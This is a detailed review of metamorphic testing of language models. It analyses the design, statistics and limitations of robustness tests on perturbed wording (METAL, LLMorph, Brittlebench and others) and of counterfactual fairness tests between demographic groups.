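Research on hiring gives evidence about fairness in both summarisation and retrieval. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave otherwise similar CVs first names typical of Black or White men or women, and compared the models' summaries on measures such as reading ease and positive tone. Up to 20% of the statistical comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference, against 3% for gender. When models ranked the CVs against a job advertisement, changing the name pushed up to 74% of the top candidates off the shortlist, though changes unrelated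 to demography, such as typos, sometimes had effects of similar size. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) tested models that reorder search results, measuring the fairness of their rankings on eight sensitive attributes. Its metric came from a 2022 evaluation exercise, so researchers were already linking fairness to retrieval before METAL appeared.

These studies change the person whom the text describes, while METAL changes the person who is asking, so they don't test quite what METAL would have tested. Telling a model the user's age might have no important effect on its summary of a news story, but expecting a low violation rate for one kind of input doesn't justify leaving fairness out for the whole task.

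### Perturbations and relations

METAL has 13 perturbation functions, which Hyun and colleagues sort by the size of the unit they alter and by their intended effect on meaning:

| Level | Preserves meaning | Changes meaning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | replace, delete, add, swap or shuffle characters; add spaces; convert to leet | – | – |
| Word | substitute synonyms; add random words | substitute antonyms | – |
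| Sentence | remove sentences | replace sentences with filler | assign a demographic group |

Leet is a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, so that "apple" becomes "4ppl3". The demographic function covers 21 descriptions of the user: three for gender, three for age, ten for race and five for sexual orientation.

The columns record each function's intended effect, which a given alteration may not have. For example, deleting one letter can turn "friend" into "fiend", although all seven character-level functions are classed as preserving meaning on the grounds that single characters have none. Removing sentences is even riskier, since it may remove the one saying that the product broke after a week.

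Hyun and colleagues also asked each of the three models under test to produce perturbations, reasoning that a good synonym depends on context, which a simple function cannot take into account. The results were uneven. One request for synonyms changed a question about what is "really bad for the body" to one about what is "truly regretful for the dead body". Because the two questions differ in meaning, different answers to them would not indicate a fault in the model.

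For robustness, METAL uses ten perturbations for each of six tasks and generates each perturbation in four ways, once with its own functions and once with each of the three models. That makes 240 relations. Fairness adds 21, and repeatability and efficiency add six each, for a total of 273. About 88% of the relations therefore test robustness, but this figure exaggerates the imbalance because the total counts robustness relations separately for every task and the 21 fairness relations only once, even though they apply to three tasks.

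The ten perturbations also varied by task. Reviews and questions are often only a sentence or two long, so removing sentences from them made little sense. Hyun and colleagues expected small changes to characters to have little effect in news articles of 10 to 20 sentences. These choices were sensible, but a higher violation rate for summaries than for sentiment may partly reflect the different perturbations.

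### The experiment and its main results

Hyun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. They used the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and compressed it to about four bits per parameter so it would run on modest hardware. They sampled 900 texts, including Amazon reviews and ABC News articles, and used 600 to test robustness and 300 to test fairness. They reused the resulting outputs to measure repeatability and response time. They ran everything five times and estimated the total at 67,800 requests and about 33 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model.

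METAL compares labels by exact match. It compares answers and summaries by similarity in meaning, with a threshold of 0.6. For retrieval, it pairs each item in the original top ten with the most similar item in the new list and averages the differences in rank. An item that moves from first to third place, for example, adds a difference of two. An average above two is a violation. As Hyun and colleagues describe it, this method sets no minimum similarity, so every item is paired. A list of entirely different facts could pass if the nearest matches were in roughly the original order.

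In the robustness tests, all three models generally had lower violation rates when they assigned labels than when they wrote free text. PaLM and GPT-3.5 had similar rates throughout. Llama 2 had the highest rate on every task except retrieval. Its rate on summaries was 0.99, so nearly every perturbation led to a summary that METAL counted as different.

Llama 2's better result on retrieval probably doesn't mean it did the task well, because a model that gives every article much the same irrelevant reply will pass a test of consistency. Hyun and colleagues found that Llama 2 often returned generic recommendations and instructions when it could not make sense of a request. Its retrieval outputs also varied the least of the three models' when they repeated the same input.

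The most striking result was for fairness in question answering, where the average violation rate was about 0.9 and all three models had similar results. There are explanations for this rate other than the alarming one, that nine in ten answers depended on the user's demographic group.

The questions came from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, which can have many good answers. *Exploring the METAL framework to test LLMs*, by a research assistant on the project, reports that PaLM sometimes answered a question when an added sentence described the person asking, but not when the question stood alone. This is a fault, but METAL compares every follow-up output with the source output, so a single missing source answer could count as a violation for all 21 groups, even if every group received the same answer. Chance is unlikely to explain PaLM's behavior, because its answers hardly varied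 when the question stayed the same. But any added sentence might have changed them, and METAL's 21 descriptions include no neutral one for comparison.

The rate also depends on what counts as one test. The set templates require all 21 follow-up outputs to match the source output. If each had an independent 10% chance of differing, the chance of at least one mismatch would be 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 0.89. Applying the template literally could therefore produce the same rate for a model that was far more consistent. Hyun and colleagues list the 21 descriptions as separate relations, which suggests that they scored each one separately. If so, the answers did change about nine times in ten.

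In the other fairness tests, PaLM had the lowest rate for toxicity detection and GPT-3.5 had the lowest for sentiment, while Llama 2 had the highest for both. PaLM's response times were the steadiest. The difference in Llama 2's response times between original and perturbed inputs ranged from about −2,500 to 2,000 seconds. The timing comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Llama 2 ran on the researchers' own equipment and the other two ran on their vendors' servers.

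### The effectiveness score

A high violation rate can mean that a perturbation is good at finding faults or that it makes texts unreadable. Hyun and colleagues therefore gave each relation an effectiveness score:

effectiveness = violation rate × perturbation quality

Suppose one perturbation deletes many letters and changes the model's answer in 80% of tests, but the quality of the altered texts is only 0.2. Its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Another perturbation substitutes reasonable synonyms and changes the answer in 40% of tests, with a quality of 0.9. Its score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The synonym substitution scores higher even though its violation rate is half that of the letter deletion.

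To calculate quality, METAL splits both texts at full stops, averages the similarity of their sentences, and multiplies this by the ratio of their sentence counts. An article that loses 5 of its 20 sentences, with an average similarity of 0.9, has a quality of 0.9 × 15/20 = 0.675. If the average similarity is 0.98 or more, METAL treats the text as unaltered and sets its quality to zero.

That cut-off is useful when a model returns a text without making the requested change, but it also penalises mild perturbations of long texts. If a typo lowers the similarity of one sentence in 20 to 0.8 and the other 19 are untouched, the average is 0.99 and the quality is zero, although a single typo in an article is among the most realistic perturbations. The formula also suits antonyms poorly, because they are meant to change the meaning and it gives higher scores to texts that stay close to the original.

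By this score, leet spelling was the most effective perturbation for toxicity detection, news classification and summarisation. Shuffling and swapping letters worked best for sentiment, while synonyms and random words worked best for question answering and retrieval. When Cho and colleagues tried leet on later models, its violation rate was 0.11, below the average of 0.18 for all their relations. They used other tasks, so the results don't conflict, but leet may not be the best choice elsewhere.

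The score also let Hyun and colleagues compare sources of perturbations. The table gives the average effectiveness against each model, with a mean across the three:

| Source of perturbations | Against PaLM | Against GPT-3.5 | Against Llama 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAL's own functions | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| PaLM | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
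| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

As Hyun and colleagues conclude, GPT-3.5 generated highly effective relations for every model, but its lead over ordinary functions is small, and the functions need no extra requests to a model. PaLM and Llama 2, but not GPT-3.5, were least effective when they wrote the tests for themselves, which is a reason not to rely on a model to test itself.

Two of METAL's creators returned to the score in a later study, *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), which looked for sets of relations that find many failures efficiently. Hyun, Ali and Babar use the term "false errors" for cases like "Nohin! - All od fr purpe", the mangled Amazon review that had earlier served as an example of a failed robustness test. The perturbation that produced it scores 0.07, given an illustrative violation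 rate of 0.68 and a quality of 0.11. A milder perturbation, with a violation rate of 0.33 and a quality of 0.87, scores 0.29.

They also changed the calculation. METAL multiplies the average test result by the average text quality, while the later procedure multiplies each test's result by the quality of its text and then averages the products. For example, if a garbled text of quality 0.1 produces a violation (scored 1) and a readable text of quality 0.9 produces a pass (scored 0), METAL's method gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the later method gives (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.05. The later score is more accurate because the only violation came from a text that hardly anyone could read.

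### Limits of the experiment

With either version of the score, someone still has to inspect the violations. Cho and colleagues point out that METAL did not check by hand how many were false alarms. In their later experiment, they examined 967 violations and judged 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a perturbation that changed too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". METAL's share of genuine violations could be higher or lower, because it used other tasks and a different comparator.

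Running every test five times would not have removed these false alarms. When Cho and colleagues repeated their failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of the false alarms due to bad perturbations recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. Repeating a test does not fix a garbled question, so a tester who kept only the violations that recurred in every run would keep a larger share of those false alarms than of the genuine faults.

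The similarity threshold of 0.6 has the same weakness. Cho and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for their own equivalence tests, but that figure does not transfer to METAL, which compares texts differently. A higher threshold in METAL could only have raised its violation rates for answers and summaries, though Llama 2's rate on summaries was already 0.99. Perturbations are hard to compare at that rate, because nearly every test fails and the effectiveness score depends almost entirely on quality.

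The comparison between models was also uneven. By Hyun and colleagues' figures, GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and PaLM had 750 billion, at least 25 times as many as the version of Llama 2 they tested. Compression may have weakened Llama 2 further. They used this version because they lacked the graphics memory to run the 70-billion-parameter one. Its poor results therefore cannot show that Meta's models were less robust than Google's or OpenAI's.

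Newer models have long since replaced all three, and the violation rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests with METAL's relations are much narrower than the original experiment. Hyun and colleagues used them in 2025 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, but only to test the robustness of sentiment analysis and summarisation. Cho and colleagues included most of them in their tests of GPT-4 and two other models, again for robustness. Neither study repeated the fairness tests, so this line of work still has no result from a newer model to compare with the rate of 0.9 for question answering.

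## Tests of robustness to changed wording

Most of METAL's tests work by changing the wording of a text, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Researchers have since applied this method to many more perturbations and to newer models. A result's meaning depends on which part of the text the tester changed and whether the change should have affected the answer.

Suppose the prompt is "Is this review positive or negative?" and the review is "The staff were helpful." A tester can change the wording at four levels:

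| Level | Altered text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The staff were hepflul. | Letters swapped |
| Word | The staff were obliging. | Synonym |
| Sentence | The staff were helpful. The hotel is on a corner. | Irrelevant sentence added |
| Prompt | Did this guest like the hotel? Answer positive or negative. | Instruction reworded |

None of these changes should affect the label. Character, word and sentence changes alter the review, while a prompt change alters the instruction. Cho and colleagues treat the rewording of instructions as a separate topic, which makes practical sense because a developer uses the same instruction for every review. An unlucky phrasing can therefore spoil every result, while a typo in one customer's review can spoil only the result for that review.

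Other changes should alter the output. For example, adding "not" to "The staff were helpful" should change the label from positive to negative. A change can also remove so much that no label is correct, as when deleting "helpful" leaves "The staff were".

### CheckList, AdvGLUE and PromptBench

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, made this distinction standard in language testing. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, describe its three types of test:

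- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences built from a template, such as "I didn't love the flight", for which the tester knows the answer.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A directional expectation test specifies which way the output may move. For example, adding a negative phrase to a negative sentence should not make it more positive.

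Ribeiro and colleagues combined these test types with a list of linguistic abilities, including handling negation, following the order of events and working out who did what to whom. The rows of the resulting matrix were abilities rather than quality attributes, and robustness and fairness were two rows among many. According to Zheng and colleagues, this method exposed basic failures in commercial language systems.

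AdvGLUE tests models on adversarially altered examples from GLUE, an established collection of language-understanding tasks. QCRI's *SST2*, a guide to one set of tests based on AdvGLUE, explains that one of the attacks used, BERT-ATTACK, finds the most important words in a sentence and replaces them. The score is the share of altered sentences that the model labels correctly, so the oracle is an answer key. The score alone doesn't show that the perturbation caused an error, since the model may have mislabelled the original sentence too.

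Kaijie Zhu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia developed PromptBench in 2023, which perturbs the instruction. According to systems-analysis.ru's *PromptRobust (benchmark)*, it is meant to measure how much small changes in the wording of a task affect the response. Its character-level attacks introduce typos, its word-level attacks substitute synonyms, and its sentence-level attacks add irrelevant sentences. A fourth level, which its creators call semantic, uses prompts translated from other languages.

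### The LLMorph experiment

Cho and colleagues have run the broadest experiment so far on changes to the input. Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue. They used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two entities are related. For each task they drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset. After they discarded cases that did not meet a relation's conditions, 561,267 tests remained.

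Ordinary functions made the simple changes, such as adding spaces, and Hermes 2 made the complex ones, such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also tested, partly on text it had generated.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example from GPT-4o. The passage said only that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. The model had to use the passage alone and answer "unknown" if it could not tell. It did so at first, but after the tool had added random spaces it answered "cirque". (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but the passage did not say so.)

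GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The rate was 12% for answering questions, 17% for inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for naming relations. The average of 18% across relations also conceals large differences:

| Change to the input | Required output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Simulated scanning errors | Same | 15% |
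| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Simulated keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Random replacement of characters | Same | 23% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Removal of keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swapping two entities whose relation has a direction | Opposite relation | 80% |

In the first row, which serves as a baseline, Cho and colleagues gave a model the same input twice. Its answers still failed the comparison in 10% of tests, so a good part of the 17% for paraphrases may have nothing to do with paraphrasing. The 10% is probably a little high as a baseline, because most rows, but not the first, give extra weight to the two tasks with the lowest violation rates. Those tasks count for more there because LLMorph could alter the question, the passage or both.

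Changes meant to alter the answer led to violations more often than most changes meant to preserve it. The models may have failed to account for words that mattered, but some of the changes may also have been irrelevant to the question, such as an antonym in an unrelated part of the passage.

At the other extreme, two relations for inference had violation rates that rounded to zero. Under one of them, if a first statement implies a second and the second implies a third, the model must not label the first as contradicting the third. Only one of the three possible labels breaks this rule, so a low violation rate is weak evidence of good reasoning.

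The answer keys revealed more faults than the relations did. On average, about 37% of source answers were wrong according to the keys, while relations failed in about 21% of tests. The two figures measure different things, because a key covers only the source answer and a relation covers both answers. Cho and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running the relations on plenty of unlabelled text, then paying people to label only the inputs that produced violations.

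They also noticed that models sometimes gave suspiciously good answers to badly garbled inputs. The datasets were public, and the models had probably trained on them. If so, the measured violation rates are lower than they would be on texts the models had never seen.

### Which violations are false alarms

To find out how many violations were genuine, Cho and colleagues took three at random from every combination of model, task and relation, and divided them among three judges. They give the sample size as 937 in their study's introduction and 967 in its results. Their later description of the tool and Terragni's column both use 937. Three violations from each of the 324 combinations would total 972, so either number is possible if some combinations had fewer than three.

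The judges considered 62% of the violations to be real faults. Apart from the bad perturbations described earlier, the main cause of false alarms was the comparator, and its errors varied with the task:

- Inference had no comparator errors, because the model chose from three fixed labels.
- In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparator did not recognise that two ways of saying "unknown" were equivalent.
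- In naming relations, 24% arose because several answers were correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

Cho and colleagues compared their result with earlier metamorphic tests of language systems, whose false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 57%. They concluded that language models had not made the problem of false alarms substantially worse.

Multiplying the 18% violation rate by 62%, which gives about 11%, does not reliably estimate the share of tests that exposed a real fault, because the judges saw the same number of violations from each relation, regardless of how often it failed. Suppose relation A fails in 800 of 1,000 tests and 90% of those failures are genuine, while relation B fails in 20 of 1,000 and 30% are genuine. An equal sample from each would put the genuine share at 60%. The overall violation rate is 820 out of 2,000, or 41%, so multiplying gives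 about 25%. But the tests found 720 + 6 = 726 real faults, which is 36%. If A had the lower share of genuine failures instead, the product would be too high.

A proper estimate would weight each combination by the number of violations it produced. Cho and colleagues report false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

Their reruns give direct evidence that the sample was unrepresentative. They repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. In the judged sample, only 21% of the genuine faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. Any mix of those two groups would give a rate between 21% and 23%, so the failures in the sample must have been less persistent than failures in general.

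Overall, 62% of the failed tests failed in at least six of the ten runs (the match with the judges' 62% is a coincidence). Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness is not a major concern. But they reran only tests that had already failed, so the reruns don't show how many passing tests would have failed on another attempt.

### Checking perturbations before use

Testers can avoid some false alarms by checking the altered text first. Racharak and colleagues give examples that show how easily a perturbation goes wrong. They swapped letters in "I'm so tired" to get "I'm so tried", which changes "tired" into a different word. They also counted it as a failure when GPT-4o called "I'm really hungry" neutral but "I'm really starving" negative, although starving is worse. In another case, the model answered that Orange County required aeroplanes to be quiet but not silent, which seems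 sensible.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a perturbation if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it, a narrower standard than keeping the meaning intact. "Starving" can therefore replace "hungry" in a question about geography, but not in a test of sentiment. A language model judged 100 examples of each perturbation on each dataset, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and merged words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered text kept all the crucial information.

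Even a small share of bad texts can matter, because they are much more likely than good texts to produce violations. If 10 texts in 1,000 are bad and all of them change the answer, while 2% of the other 990 also change it, about a third of the violations are false alarms. With 2 bad texts in 1,000, false alarms fall to about 9% of violations.

*LGMT* (2026), a tool for testing logical reasoning, reduces the risk of unintentionally changing a text's meaning by altering the logic before the wording. It uses 20 relations to rewrite statements in formal logic, then translates only the changed statements into English. For example, "if it rains, the match is off" is logically equivalent to "if the match is on, it is not raining". The translation can still go wrong, but the tester doesn't have to rely on a synonym list to decide whether two texts mean the same. The tool comes with 3,091 groups of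 related tests and results for six models.

### Prompts about code

For code, a tester can reword the request for a program or alter an existing program that the model has to analyse. Turbulence, a benchmark for code generation, uses templates to vary the request. Zheng and colleagues explain that each template yields a "neighbourhood" of related programming questions, and that models often do not solve every question in a neighbourhood. A template might ask for the sum of the numbers between two positions in a list, with different positions in each question. A model that succeeds for positions 2 and 5 but fails for 3 and 9 has a weakness that a test with only one question could easily miss. Because the correct programs differ between questions, the tester has to check that each program works for its own question, not that the programs are identical.

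When rewording a prompt leaves the request unchanged, the programs a model writes from the two versions should behave alike. *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations* reports tests that changed the letter case of prompts, duplicated them or paraphrased them. For one public and four private models, changing the letter case did not violate this relation. Mathematical notation is harder for models. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which models struggled to produce consistent programs after researchers rewrote a formula in an equivalent form, such as changing 2(x + 1) to 2x + 2. Simplifying the formulas first reduced the problem.

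Code makes outputs easier to compare, as Terragni points out, because a program either compiles or does not, and either passes its tests or fails them. But it is harder to perturb code safely, because changes that look harmless can alter what the program does. For example, converting a "for" loop to a "while" loop, a standard example of a safe change, can change how a Java program behaves if the loop contains a "continue" statement. In the "for" loop, "continue" still advances the counter. If the "while" loop advances its counter only on the last line, "continue" skips that line and the program may never finish. In that case, a model is right to give different answers about the two versions.

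Whether a change is harmless also depends on what counts as behaviour. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a rewritten Java program still does the same thing. The researchers altered the original programs in six ways, such as adding a comment, an import or a new field, and claim only that these edits preserve behaviour under the definition they adopted. A new field normally has no effect, but it changes the output of a program that lists its own fields.

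Memorisation, as well as fragility, can cause performance to drop after a harmless change. Zheng and colleagues cite work on program repair in which performance fell more when the model showed signs of having memorised the original code. In such cases, the result on the altered code is probably the better measure of what the model can do with new code.

### Which wording changes still alter answers

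Racharak and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, with mostly handwritten perturbations. Without worked examples, GPT-4o had violation rates of 12% to 16% for sentiment, and Gemini 10% to 26%. Gemini did worst when an added clause referred to the past, as in "Not sure how it was like before but now I'm so tired". A misspelling of "sclerosis" reversed Gemini's answer about whether a military academy would reject an applicant with that disease. Each rate comes from only 50 tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

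On the questions, violation rates ranged from 12% to 40%. Supplying background information reduced them to between 2% and 14% for every perturbation except negation, which still had rates of 16% to 36%. The higher rates for negation may reflect a flaw in the perturbation rather than poor handling of negation by the models. The relation expects a negation to reverse the answer or adjust it appropriately, but the published example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means almost the same thing, so a model would be right to keep its answer.

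The same group later built PromptOps, a visual tool for designing tests of robustness, fairness and logical consistency (Sontesadisai, Sae-Ngow and colleagues, 2025). Zheng and colleagues report that it has nine types of perturbation, and that a preliminary trial tested the same two models on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The share of answers that changed ranged from small to more than 30%, depending on the setting.

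The tests by Romanou and colleagues, in a version dated October 2026, include stronger models. Each figure below is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging perturbation of its type, averaged over six multiple-choice datasets:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
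| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding puts stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Padding had little effect on the two commercial models but badly disrupted the smallest Llama. Word-level noise affected every model, and GPT-5 lost almost as much accuracy as a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with its usual settings. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss across three kinds of word-level noise fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

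Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Smaller models have done worse: *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion parameters fell 6 to 10 points on ARC, a set of school science questions.

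A fall in accuracy is not a violation rate, and it can be much smaller. If rewording 100 questions turns ten right answers wrong and nine wrong answers right, accuracy falls by one point although 19 answers have changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure brittleness, the share of the variation in a model's correctness that comes from different wordings of the same question:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

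brittleness = V_prompt / Var(Y)

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V_item is the variation between questions, and V_prompt is the average variation between wordings of one question. Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded two ways, and gets one right both times and the other right only once. Then V_item is 0.0625, V_prompt is 0.125, and brittleness is two thirds.

Brittleness was above 25% for the commercial models and about 50% for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits, because each test ran only once and some answers would have changed without any rewording. The ratio can also make a very accurate model look unstable. If a model always gets 99 questions right and gets the hundredth right in half its wordings, its brittleness is about 50%, roughly the same as for most of the open models.

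The results matter for comparisons between models too. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

Later tests of newer models have had mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts and two other models to check the results, which left 262 pairs. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they made the kind of choice under study. Individual choices may still have changed in both directions without changing the overall rate.

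*AlienBench* (2026) scores models on the novelty of the imaginary creatures they describe. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.3 with the standard prompt and 6.6 with one that began by asking it to "picture an organism". GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 with the standard prompt, but ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across five rewordings and overtook Opus in two of them. The average for each reworded prompt comes from only ten responses, and some rewordings change the meaning. One says that the creature evolved on its planet and another mentions an alien world, either of which could reasonably lead a writer to invent something different.

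### Long outputs and natural errors

*AlienBench* is unusual in testing long, open-ended answers. Most of the other experiments reduce the output to a label, a letter or a short sentence (LLMorph's prompt for questions specifies a short sentence), which makes comparison easy but can hide changes in the rest of the answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a study that compared the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning on mathematical and scientific problems, and found that accuracy was a poor guide to whether those steps were robust. Romanou and colleagues also found that perturbations consistently lowered the quality of written reasoning, though they used another language model, GPT-5, to judge it.

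Errors that people actually make have also had little testing. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists mistakes from speech recognition and scanned documents alongside ordinary typos and bad grammar. Testers usually simulate such errors. Racharak and colleagues, for example, used a script to swap neighbouring letters at random, whereas people tend to misspell particular words in particular ways. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) tests grammatical and dialect variants as well as typos, and notes that sensitivity to such variation has received little attention. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises earlier work for using a narrow set of perturbations on small academic datasets.

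The number of errors matters as much as their type. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each prompt, the accuracy of two large open models fell fairly steadily, so a result for "typos" means little unless the tester knows how many a typical user makes. Real messages also combine different faults. On one dataset, some pairs of perturbations lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone, and the drop depended on which was applied first. Hyun and colleagues have used search algorithms to look for damaging combinations, but the worst combination a search can find may not be one that users often type.

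## Tests of fairness between demographic groups

The fairness tests described so far change only a person's demographic group and require the output to stay the same. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls this property counterfactual fairness (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025).

Tests of group fairness compare average outcomes between groups. To test statistical parity, one of the measures in the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), a tester checks whether the rate of favourable decisions differs between groups.

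The two tests can disagree about the same model. Suppose a tester submits ten CVs to a hiring model, once with a man's name and once with a woman's:

| CVs | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong ones | shortlisted | shortlisted |
| Two borderline ones, for engineering jobs | shortlisted | rejected |
| Two borderline ones, for nursing jobs | rejected | shortlisted |
| Three weak ones | rejected | rejected |

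The model shortlists five of the ten CVs under either gender, so it passes the group test. But swapping the gender changes the decision for four of the ten, a violation rate of 40% on the counterfactual test.

Now suppose another model ignores names, and so passes the counterfactual test, but rejects anyone with a career break of more than a year and shortlists everyone else. If 20 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have had such a break, the model shortlists 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Swapping names will not reveal this gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on how much a career break matters for the job.

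Most fairness tests of language models are counterfactual. These tests need no data about real applicants. Parziale and colleagues also argue that group averages are unreliable because a model's answers depend too much on wording and context.

### Generating the test cases

Three frameworks from 2025 automate these tests. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 relations. The simplest adds an attribute to a question, so the model describes the key skills of an engineer and then those of a Catholic engineer. Others change a person's name, ask for a score from one to five, or have the model finish a sentence. Three relations avoid comparing two free texts. In one, the tester asks the model for advice for a pansexual athlete, then asks it whether the same advice would suit any athlete, yes or no.

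GPT-4o mini writes Meta-Fair's prompts, but it selects the attributes from a fixed catalogue. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues did not restrict the choice, models repeatedly selected a few attributes, such as "non-binary" and "bisexual".

Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, borrow methods from conventional software testing. They divide the possible inputs into classes, draw cases from each class, and alter these to make more. They then use eight relations to produce the follow-up inputs. They mainly look for intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to a combination of groups, such as older Black women. Tests of one attribute at a time can miss this bias.

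CAFFE, the framework by Parziale and colleagues, starts from the known stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence calls gay men emotionally fragile and the second says the same of straight men. CAFFE reduces each pair to a topic and two groups. GPT-4o mini then writes 12 pairs of prompts for each topic and each of four purposes, such as asking a question or seeking a recommendation, for a total of 72,384 pairs. Parziale and colleagues stopped at 12 because further prompts added little new vocabulary. They call this vocabulary measure bias coverage, but a varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the prompts expose many kinds of unfair behaviour.

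### Judging the outputs

The frameworks differ most in how they decide whether two answers are equivalent:

| | Meta-Fair | GenFair | CAFFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 11, from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3-mini | GPT-4 and Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Comparator | Llama 3.3 70B for ten relations, fixed rules for four | Emotion classifier that compares tone | Similarity score with a threshold of 0.9 |
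| Reported violation rate | 29% | 73% and 69% | 71% to 99% |
| Human check of verdicts | 670 flagged tests | None reported | None reported |

Only Romero-Arjona and colleagues measured how often their judge was wrong. They had two people label 470 tests, then compared the judgments of nine language models with those labels. On the seven relations that compare two answers, 76% of the pairs that Llama 3.3 flagged were biased, and it found 67% of all the biased pairs. When given only the follow-up answer, 93% of the cases it flagged were biased, but it found only 20% of the biased cases. This is good evidence for the metamorphic approach, because much of the bias could be detected only by comparing the two answers.

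In the main experiment, Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 3,350 tests on each of the 11 models, and two annotators reviewed 670 of the flagged results. They report a precision of 92%, but this figure must exclude the 86 tests that the annotators considered invalid, because one relation has a precision of 100% even though 13 of its 50 reviewed tests were invalid. Both annotators independently confirmed bias in 79.6% of the sample, so about one in five of the reviewed tests was unusable, disputed or a false alarm.

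Some of the invalid tests had changed the question. For example, asking for personal development tips "from a Taoist perspective" calls for different tips. In others, a model took names such as Krishna and Moses to mean the religious figures.

The sample contained 50 tests from almost every relation, regardless of how many tests had been flagged for each. Weighting the relations by their number of flagged tests raises the confirmed share to about 84%, which implies genuine bias in roughly 24% of all tests. This estimate still depends heavily on sentence completion, where the judge flagged 85% of tests. One of these tests used sentences about the aspirations of "a child" and "a child from a poor family". The model may complete them differently because of a stereotype or simply because the second gives more information.

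GenFair's results are harder to interpret. Srinivasan and Abdel give no error rate for the emotion classifier, and they report the models' temperature, which controls randomness, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, some differences in tone would appear even if the group stayed the same. Two answers can also have the same tone but recommend different things.

CAFFE's violation rates are the highest, but they depend almost entirely on the similarity score used to compare answers. Parziale and colleagues tried three scores, all with a threshold of 0.9. On answers from GPT-4o mini, 75% of pairs failed under a score based on which words tend to occur together, while at most 6.32% failed under one based on a small language model. They chose the first because it found the most "fairness bugs". This criterion favors whichever score produces the most failures, whether or not those failures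 reflect unfairness.

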